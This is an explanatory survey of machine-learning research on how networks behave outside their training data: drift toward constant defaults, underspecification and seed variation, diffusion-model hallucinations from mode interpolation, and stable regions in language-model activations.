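Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds a constant called a bias. One explanation is that training tends to produce weights that respond strongly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs lie. Suppose a unit has weights (3, 0) and a bias of 2. A typical training input has features (1, 0), and the unit returns 5. An unfamiliar input has features (0.1, 1), which is about the same length but points in a different direction, and the unit returns 2.3, of which 2 is the bias.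 This loss of signal compounds from layer to layer until the output depends mainly on the biases.

Kang and colleagues observed this shrinkage in the later layers of networks given rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They also computed what small networks trained on digits and photographs would output if the features at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the best constant guess. Their theory only partly explains this match. In a simplified network, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore approximates the best constant only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

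They also found exceptions. When they altered images of digits to fool the network, the images produced larger features than ordinary digits, and predictions further from the constant. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions drifted towards the constant when the researchers blurred the faces, but not when they added speckled noise. The noise raised the age estimates, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can produce larger features when it exaggerates a pattern that the network relies on.

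### Choosing a cautious default

If a network tends to fall back on the best constant guess, its designers can choose a loss that makes that guess safe. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task in which a system earns +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. They trained one network to predict the reward for each action, and had the system take the action with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while declining always earns 0, so the system declines when the network falls back on the best constant guess. An ordinary classifier falls back on class frequencies and has no option to decline.

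On four image datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the reward-predicting network declined more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier, which almost never declined. The researchers don't present this as the best available method. It fails where the network's outputs don't drift toward the default, and the default itself needs checking for each dataset. For example, if one class made up 90% of the training data, always naming it would earn 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so the network would default to naming that class instead of declining.

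### Reconciling growth and drift

A single network can show both patterns. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. If an unfamiliar input lies in a direction to which the weights barely respond, the output is tiny, but scaling up the input enough can still make the output arbitrarily large. Hein and colleagues scale the input without limit. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of limited length, and most of their experiments change what an image shows rather than how large its pixel values are.

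The number of dimensions affects which of these is more common. On a number line with data on both sides of zero, an input can leave the data only by going further in a direction they already cover. An image with thousands of pixels can be unfamiliar in many directions without being larger than any training image.

Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about unlimited growth to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation. They note that softmax probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Bounded outputs are not necessarily cautious, though. The probabilities from Hein and colleagues' classifiers approach 1, and the sigmoid network levelled off at 20 and 23, while the best constant guess for x² between −3 and 3 is 3.

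Layer normalisation is a common step that subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation, so that doubling them all makes no difference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that in extremely wide, fully connected networks, a single such step anywhere is enough to keep the trained network's average output bounded for every possible input. Without one, there are training sets for which the output grows without limit. They tested small networks on proteins larger than any in the training data. Those with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 for those without. (R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.)

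The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some networks with layer normalisation have parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking features in networks with and without normalisation, so normalisation doesn't account for the drift.

### Transformers

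*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) describes tests of small transformers that had to infer a function from several input-output pairs in the prompt and predict its output for a new input. During training, the functions were polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines with coefficients in that range, the mean squared error was about 0.000009. The error rose to 0.62 when the coefficients could be as large as 3, and to 27 when they could be as large as 10. Ordinary least squares, a standard method for fitting lines, recovers all these lines exactly from the same examples.

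The transformers' outputs stopped growing at fixed limits, regardless of the examples in the prompt. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) had already reported limits of about ±13.7 for a larger transformer and ±12 for a smaller one. Naim and colleagues prove that the normalisation just before the output imposes a bound. Earlier normalisation alone does not bound the output, because connections that skip layers can carry large values past it.

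Removing the bound did not make the transformers accurate. A version trained without the final normalisation had an error of 36 when the coefficients could be as large as 10. The researchers suspect that attention, the mechanism that weights the tokens in a prompt, is also partly responsible. When the new input lay far outside the training range, the first layer concentrated its attention on the equivalent of about 1.8 tokens. *SSA* (2025) describes attention collapsing in a similar way onto a single unusually large number. But spreading the attention out again did not fix the errors, even in transformers trained that way from the start, so the concentration may be as much an effect of the problem as a cause.

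Pretraining also affects how a model extrapolates. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found that forecasts from TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, stayed within or close to the range of the values the model had been shown. The paper attributes this to pretraining tasks in which the answers nearly always fell inside the range of the examples. The limit is evidently not inherent in this family of models, because a later version tested in *TabularMath* (2026) did follow the targets beyond the training range, with a median R² of 0.76, though it got only 7.8% of those answers exactly right.

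For a pretrained language model, the best constant guess is to give each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the less certain one such model was about the next token, the closer its predictions came to these frequencies. Some individual neurons move predictions towards or away from the token frequencies. Others lower the model's confidence by adding length to the representation in directions that barely affect the logits, so that the final normalisation shrinks the parts that do affect them. These measurements used ordinary text, so they are evidence about how the model handles uncertainty more than about how it handles unfamiliar input.

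Token frequencies are of little use for predicting how a chatbot will respond to an unusual request. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied whole answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on multiple-choice and trivia questions, and rated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. On unfamiliar test questions, the fine-tuned model's answers drifted towards those in the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. When half of those examples had the answer B and half had C, the model moved towards an even split between B and C, even though the familiar examples used all four letters equally.

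The same method can produce a cautious default. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to questions chosen regardless of familiarity, the model gave that answer about equally often however familiar the question was. They found a similar effect in models trained to predict rewards. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the model tended to predict a high reward for any unfamiliar answer, right or wrong.

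### What architecture settles and data do not

Like the three points in the polynomial example, the five examples of x² leave the value at x = 10 open. Adding 8.4·max(0, x − 5) to the network would raise it from 58 to exactly 100 without changing the fit. Training rarely adds a bend where no example calls for one, which is one form of a general preference for simple functions, so someone who knows the architecture can expect a straight line anyway. The behaviour is undetermined but largely predictable, though how much one can predict differs from case to case:

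| Network and inputs | What one can usually foresee | What one has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or GELU units, unbounded output | A straight line along each direction | Its slope |
| Sigmoid hidden units | A plateau | Its height on each side |
| ReLU classifier, inputs of unlimited size | Near-certainty in almost every direction | Which class it favours |
| Normalisation just before the output | A bounded output | The bound, and the value within it |
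| Many dimensions, inputs of ordinary size | A drift towards the best constant guess | Whether the input exaggerates a feature the network relies on |

The last row is the least certain because it is based on a tendency with known exceptions. It is also the closest to how people use image classifiers and language models, which often receive unfamiliar inputs but rarely extremely large ones.

None of the entries in the middle column depends on the true value far from the data. The outputs of several networks with the same architecture can therefore agree there and all be wrong. Rocha and colleagues found this when they tested whether groups of networks could identify which questions to leave unanswered.

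## Why the training data cannot settle which function is learned

A ReLU network's output follows a straight line far from its training data, but networks with the same architecture can follow different lines. Even much closer to the data, they can follow different rules that give the same answer on every training example. The rule a network learns depends partly on things that nobody regards as decisions, such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

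### The set of equally good models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out the definition that most later work uses. Let F be all the functions a model can represent, and let P be the distribution that the training examples come from. The risk of a function f is its average loss on that distribution,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

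where ℓ measures how far the output f(x) is from the label y. F* is the set of functions whose risk is close to the lowest achievable. With ε for a small tolerance,

F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }.

A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different members of F*. Developers usually check a model on held-out test examples, which also come from P. The test estimates R(f), which is nearly the same for every member of F*, so developers cannot use it to distinguish between them.

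One of the paper's examples has only two parameters. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days for which people stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. If the growth rate is 0.1 per day, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both fit the counts. In a city of a million people, the first pair gives a peak of about 153,000 people infected at once, and the second about 15,000. Distinguishing the pairs would take a different kind of data, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious, because more early case counts would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise.

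### Failures that every training run shares

Sometimes the wrong rule scores better on the training distribution than the right one. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink that doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information. A network that ignored the ink would have scored worse, so F* contains no such network.

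In an underspecified pipeline, F* does contain a model with the right rule, but the score does not favor it over the other models in F*. The game-playing agent that ran to the end of the level is closer to this case, because heading for the coin would have earned it at least as much reward in training.

Retraining on the same data will reproduce a structural failure but may remove one caused by underspecification. Researchers can therefore test for underspecification by training the same pipeline several times with different seeds and comparing the models on unfamiliar inputs. If the models score equally on ordinary data but disagree on unfamiliar inputs, the pipeline is underspecified. Agreement does not rule out underspecification, because the training procedure might lead every run to the same member of F*.

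### Fifty image classifiers and a stress test

A stress test runs a model on inputs designed to check behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. Some compare accuracy across groups of people or change the source of the test data. Others alter one detail that shouldn't affect the output and check whether it does.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained checkpoint. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

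| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 copies would be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

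Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points on average, far more than a better random seed could recover, so most of the failure was common to all of them. On ObjectNet the copies had almost the same accuracy, yet two copies gave different answers on about 51% of the images, compared with 25% on ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Part of this disagreement arises because there are many ways to be wrong, but similar scores are still weak evidence of similar behaviour.

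The researchers found the same kind of variation in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The correlation between the models' judgements and human ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seeds.

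### Two grammar rules that fit the same sentences

It is hard to say what rule each copy has learned from photographs. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) designed a problem whose two candidate rules they knew in advance. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using a vocabulary of 72 words. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

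Two rules fit every question in the training data. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. To find out which rule a model had learned, the researchers tested it on sentences for which the two rules produce different questions. For example, the linear rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores 0% on these sentences if it follows the linear rule and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule.

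The training data could also include a second task, copying a statement unchanged. This task allowed the researchers to include statements with a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", without ever showing how to turn one into a question. Linguists call this placement of the clause centre embedding. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end.

Models from all 50 seeds scored 100% on ordinary test questions. When there was nothing to copy, or only right-branching sentences, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied sentences had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. Copying a sentence doesn't show which auxiliary a question should begin with, so both rules remained in F* in every condition, but the copied sentences changed which rule the models tended to learn. Qin and colleagues explain that a tree structure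 is a more efficient way to predict the words of centre-embedded sentences. Presumably, a model that has learned a tree structure can reuse it for questions.

They then combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 copied sentences, mixing the two kinds of copied sentence in five different proportions. They trained 50 seeds on each mixture and measured accuracy on the separating sentences every 2,000 steps. Their measure of instability was the average change between one measurement and the next,

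TV = (1/T) · Σ |Acc_t − Acc_(t−1)|,

where T is the number of measurements. On every mixture, the stable runs ended near 0% or near 100%. Mixed data made more runs unstable. In those runs, accuracy on the separating sentences kept swinging up and down while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady, so the final behaviour depended on when training happened to stop. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching, some stable runs followed one rule and some the other. An average over those seeds would describe none of them.

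The variety of the data mattered too. When the centre-embedded sentences to be copied had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures among them, training was stable but the models memorised. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures from the training data and failed on new ones. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, adding variety to the other 1% took the models through the same stages, but they ended with the linear rule.

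A second task gave similar results. The models had to put sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacock smiled" into the present tense, and could learn to make the verb agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. In training, the two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so either rule gave the right answer. When 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, the models from most random seeds did worse than chance on right-branching sentences whose nouns differed in number. When half the training sentences had centre embedding, the models from most seeds made the verb agree with its subject.

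Qin and colleagues used tiny models and an artificial grammar, and they warn that the results may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

Suppose a dataset contains only red circles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue triangles labelled 3. The labels could refer to colour or to shape. The data cover three of the nine combinations of colour and shape. A rule can give any of the three labels to each of the six missing combinations, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the data. Adding more examples of the same three combinations, with the same labels, would not rule out any of these rules.

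Bayes' theorem makes the same point for any two rules, A and B, that agree on every combination the data can contain:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Both rules predict the data equally well, so the first ratio on the right equals 1 however large the dataset grows. The data therefore never change the odds between the rules, and in machine learning the inductive bias sets the starting odds.

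A single red square would show whether colour or shape is the better guide, although 243 of the 729 rules would still fit. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the problem cannot be solved without such extra information, because someone who chooses the task after training can always choose the cue that the model ignores. They add that conference papers often claim to have solved it, usually by relying on a hidden assumption. A few examples that break the pattern can be enough, but the problem becomes harder as their share of the data shrinks.

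Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that scores on data from the training distribution cannot identify the model that will work best elsewhere, and that scaling up data and architectures cannot by itself supply the missing knowledge. The second conclusion applies in full only to features that keep coinciding however much data developers collect. A larger collection of text or photographs usually contains new kinds of example as well as more of the old kinds, and some of the new ones may separate features that coincided in the smaller collection.

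### The case that training favours simple functions

Critics of this counting argument say that training strongly favours simple functions instead of picking from F* at random, so the number of functions that fit the data doesn't make the outcome unpredictable. This preference is why networks with far more parameters than examples can work well on new data at all.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this on a dataset much like the one above. The images showed simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all coincided with the label. They trained three kinds of network and tested them on images that broke the pattern. All three overwhelmingly followed colour. Two of them matched the colour label nearly 100% of the time and each of the other labels about 33% of the time, which is chance with three classes. The ranking of the cues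 hardly varied across ten random initialisations.

Their explanation starts from the fact that many parameter settings produce the same function. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues had argued in 2019 that if one picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f obeys roughly

p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. If a = 1, a function that needs ten more bits to describe has an upper limit about a thousand times lower.

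Nobody can compute K(f) exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by finding the smallest network that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking closely matched the order in which the networks favoured the cues. The estimate is a little circular, since it measures what is easy for a network of a particular design, but networks of other designs also favoured colour.

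The inequality describes randomly chosen parameters, but real training adjusts parameters step by step. The researchers therefore took networks that had learned to sort by shape, size or orientation, disturbed their parameters and trained them again. The larger the disturbance, the more often these networks switched to sorting by colour. Networks that already sorted by colour kept doing so even after large disturbances. The region of parameter space from which training leads to sorting by colour therefore appears to be much larger than the regions that lead to sorting by the other features.

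This is good evidence that the outcome is not arbitrary. The data do not determine the label of a red square, but someone who knows about the bias can predict which label the network will give. It also shows why agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the data determine which function is learned, since networks trained from ten seeds all classified by colour when shape fit the data equally well.

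Teney and colleagues trained several models at once and penalised them for responding to the same features of an input. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the image. Changing only the random seed doesn't always reveal such alternatives.

### Simple need not mean intended

A preference for simple functions helps on data like the training data, where any rule in F* works. On other data, it helps only if the simplest rule that fits is also the one the designers want. If they wanted the network to recognise shapes, the bias towards colour makes it fail in the same way every time. In a more troubling example, Scimeca and colleagues found that networks trained on photographs of faces relied most on ethnicity when ethnicity, gender and age all coincided with the label.

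Models can also learn shortcuts in language tasks. Mucsányi and colleagues describe models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can learn that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first, and so conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

Which rule counts as simpler also depends on the rest of the training data. In the grammar experiment, moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule, and none of the 50 models trained on questions alone learned the correct one. Adding centre-embedded sentences for the models to copy made them favour the correct rule instead. Designers who know what to add can therefore influence which rule a model learns, even with data that doesn't directly distinguish between the rules.

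The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The simplicity bias rules out the unqualified claim that training could return any function in F*, but it does not show whether the intended function is the simplest one that fits. Answering that requires knowledge of the task and the data.

### Seed variation in larger models

Underspecification might exist but cause little variation in practice if language models converged on the same behaviour whatever the seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size generally had consistent accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests. The only two outliers were 410-million-parameter runs, and both had sudden spikes in training loss.

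As with the image classifiers on ObjectNet, the models' scores were more similar than their individual answers. Agreement on those answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a test has four options and the models pick each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62% of the time.

The disagreement was greatest where the models had the least data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of the seeds at each size. The models came to agree closely on frequent tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability. Averaged over all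 tokens, the larger models' predictions became more similar late in training, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they had been at the start.

Results for larger language models also look fairly stable on ordinary tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a model with three billion parameters. Scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points, which was enough to change whether the training method under study appeared to help or hurt.

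Abilities that go beyond the training examples can vary much more. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers and then tested on longer inputs. At many model sizes, models trained with different random seeds fell into two groups, one that handled the longer inputs well and one that handled them badly. A graph with one run at each size can therefore show either a sudden jump in ability or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

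*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports six fine-tuning runs of a speech recogniser built on a two-billion-parameter language model. All six used the same 460 hours of clearly read English and started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings of the same kind, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, which has more varied speakers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run with the lowest error on the first set had the highest on Common Voice.

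With an eight-billion-parameter model, the corresponding ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The larger model's size may have reduced the variation, but the researchers used only three seeds for it, and fewer seeds tend to produce a narrower range. On average, six draws from a normal distribution span about one and a half times as much as three.

Adding data did not reliably reduce the variation either. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequal the error rates were for different groups of speakers. The spread in this inequality between seeds rose by 37% when the training set grew from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings, and it also rose when training went through the same recordings three times instead of once. The spread fell on most measures when they expanded the training set to 960 hours with more difficult recordings. This is consistent with new kinds of examples mattering more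 than extra examples of the old kind, though their attempt to separate variety from quantity was inconclusive.

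## Points between known examples in image generators and language models

An image generator can end up between its training examples even on an ordinary request. It builds each picture from random noise in many small steps, which sometimes end at a point that resembles no training image. A language model normally computes its activations from real text, but researchers can replace an activation with a point partway between two others and observe the effect. In both cases the model has learned the surrounding region well but has had little or no training at the point itself.

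### Why samples land between clusters

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and a network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the network's estimate. Apart from its sign and a scale factor, the estimate is the score function,

s(x) = ∇ log p(x),

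where p(x) is the density of the noisy data at x and ∇ is the gradient (for a single number, the slope). The score points in the direction in which the data become denser fastest, so each step moves the sample towards places where data are more common.

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, studied what happens between separate clusters of data. Their simplest dataset consisted of single numbers in three equally common clusters. The clusters were bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.05. Near a cluster with centre μ, the score is (μ − x)/σ², which always points back to the centre. Between two clusters, the nearer one dominates. At x = 1.49 the score is about −189, which pushes a sample down towards 1, and at x = 1.51 it is about +189, which pushes it up towards 2. The score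 therefore reverses almost completely over a distance of 0.02. (Noise blurs the clusters, so the reversal is sharpest in the last steps, when little noise is left.)

The network learned a smoother curve. In the last steps almost no training point falls near 1.5, so an error there barely affects the training loss. A smooth curve that climbs from negative to positive values is close to zero for a stretch. A sample there gets only a weak push to either side, so the steps can run out before it reaches a cluster.

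Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points grouped in clusters, then generated 100 million samples. Some landed between the clusters, where there were no training points. A midpoint between clusters is ten standard deviations from the nearest centres. In 100 million draws from the true distribution, only 0.2 points on average would fall more than six standard deviations from their cluster's centre. The researchers call the effect mode interpolation, where a mode is a region of high density, and call the resulting samples hallucinations.

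Samples between clusters became rarer with more training data and more sampling steps. They were also rarer between clusters that were farther apart. When the researchers moved one cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and the cluster at 2 than between the clusters at 1 and 2. When they replaced the learned score with the true one, no samples fell between clusters, so the error was in the learned score, not the sampling procedure.

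The researchers then arranged 25 clusters in a square grid, and the stray samples lay between nearest neighbours. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, clusters level with each other were no longer nearest neighbours, and no samples appeared on the horizontal lines between them. The gaps between nearest neighbours and the gaps along these horizontal lines are both inside the convex hull of the data, so the hull doesn't predict which gaps the samples will fall into.

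### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

The next dataset consisted of black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of 0.5. No training image showed the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did.

Averaging pixels would produce faint grey shapes, which these images do not show. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation instead takes place in the network's representations. In their two-dimensional plot of activations from the network's narrowest layer, images with two squares lay between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. The plot is only suggestive, because the plotting method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances reliably.

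Image generators were also notorious for drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. One explanation was that hands in training photographs are often small or partly hidden. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it still produced hands with missing fingers or with six to eight fingers, so the error can occur without poor visibility. The case for mode interpolation is weaker here than in one dimension because the true score for photographs of hands is unknown, so nobody can check whether using it would remove the extra fingers.

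### Instability along the sampling path

At every step, the network's estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the finished image. For valid samples, that estimate usually settles before the end. For samples between clusters it keeps changing, because a small movement can alter which cluster the sample most resembles. Aithal and colleagues used this to build a detector. It computes the variance of the estimate over n steps,

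Hal(x) = (1/n) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̂ᵢ is the estimated final image at step i and x̄ is the average of these estimates. It then discards the samples with the highest values. In the synthetic tests, it removed over 95% of the invalid samples and kept 96% of the valid ones. On 130 generated hands that the researchers labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the invalid images and kept 81% of the others.

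Even with the better figures, filtering discards many valid samples when invalid ones are rare. If 50 of 1,000 images are invalid, a filter that catches 95% of them and keeps 95% of the valid images will discard about 48 invalid images and 48 valid ones.

Invalid samples do more harm if they end up in training data. When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model only on its predecessor's output, the share of invalid samples grew with each generation. By the twentieth, these samples had filled the gaps between the 25 original clusters, which had almost merged into one. Filtering each generation's output with the detector slowed this process.

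The detector did much worse in a later test. In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) used it to discard 10% of the samples from three models. This removed 12% and 18% of the invalid images in two datasets of shapes and 9% in a dataset of hands, while discarding samples at random would remove about 10%. Triaridis and colleagues generated images in 25 steps, while Aithal and colleagues had used 1,000 for their shapes. Fewer steps give the detector less to measure, which may explain part of the difference.

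### Sharpening the score

Triaridis and colleagues try to keep samples out of the gaps. At each step of generation, a classifier identifies the class that the noisy image most resembles, and the method pushes the image towards that class, which can change from step to step. This reduced the number of invalid images by 74% and 73% in two datasets of shapes and by 45% in a dataset of hands. Choosing a class at the start and pushing towards it throughout reduced the number by only 11% and 18% in two of the three datasets and slightly increased it in the other.

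Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the underlying explanation by varying the smoothness itself. Penalising large weights made the learned score smoother, and so did training on fewer examples. Both changes put more samples between the clusters. The researchers also prove that a model with a smooth score must place some samples there. At a distance δ from a dense region, the model's density satisfies

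p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the model's lowest density at the edge of the dense region, S limits the size of the learned score and L limits how quickly the score changes from place to place. The score is the slope of the log density, so a gentle score cannot make the density fall steeply. The bound shrinks as δ grows, which agrees with the finding that clusters further apart have fewer samples between them.

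Their remedy, a training penalty on overly smooth scores, reduced invalid samples by up to about 25%. They also report that the method of Triaridis and colleagues makes a model's outputs less varied, but Triaridis and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in their own tests on ImageNet. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes using the score's second derivative to find where the score needs sharpening.

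Smoothing the score is probably also what allows diffusion models to produce new images, so sharpening it everywhere could prevent that. A network that learned the exact score of a finite training set would lead every sample back to one of the training points. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows that when the training points are spread evenly along a line, smoothing the score makes the generated samples fill in the line between them. The same mechanism can produce both valid and invalid images. Triaridis and colleagues give the example of skin tone, where a tone between two in the training data is still a real one. A finger position between two others, however, can add or remove a finger. Their method needs someone to choose classes whose blends are invalid, so that it leaves the useful blends alone.

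An image alone doesn't always show whether a blend is valid or an error. In the dataset of Aithal and colleagues, a triangle beside a square is valid and two squares are not. The reverse is true in a dataset by Triaridis and colleagues, where each image repeats a single kind of shape. The training images don't fully settle the question either, because a set with no repeated shapes also fits a rule that allows them. The researchers could count errors because they knew the rules that generated the images.

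### Stable regions in language models

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, examined what happens between two such vectors. They took two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the first prompt again with A replaced by

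A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the output of the last layer moved. If the rest of the network were a straight-line function, this distance would grow in proportion to α.

One pair of prompts consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the output hardly changed at first, then switched abruptly, then hardly changed again. The result was different for two prompts about a cloud rising from a dusty book, one ending in "mist" and the other in "dust". Here the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the activations of a trained model fall into stable regions, within which small changes have little effect, and that prompts with similar meanings tend to share a region. (They plotted each change as a fraction of the total, so the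 steady change from "mist" to "dust" may also have been a small one.)

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with up to seven billion parameters. The switch was sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly constant rate, so the flat stretches come from training. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

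Stable regions are much larger than the flat-sided regions of a ReLU network, in which the same units are on for every input. Moving between two unrelated prompts changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of Qwen's units, while the output seemed to cross only one boundary. An activation can therefore move a long way from any real example without much effect, and then a small further step can change the prediction completely.

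### Testing whether the plateaus correct errors

One explanation for these flat stretches, also called activation plateaus, is that they correct errors. Researchers commonly assume that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature also produces a faint signal along the directions of others. To compute reliably, the network would have to suppress these faint signals while still responding to the active features.

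Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, derived a test from this idea. If the network corrects errors in this way, a push along one feature's direction should have more effect than an equally large push divided between two. They estimated directions from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned an early activation towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until a late activation had changed by a set amount. Let u and v be the pushes along the two directions at that point, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone. The researchers fitted the equation

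uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. If p is larger, a push that mixes directions has to go further than a push in a single direction. The median p was 2.30 for directions from matched prompts and about 2 for random directions and other controls. The average p for directions from matched prompts was above 2 in all six models tested. The main model, Gemma-2-9B, belongs to the family that Janiak and colleagues had listed as an exception.

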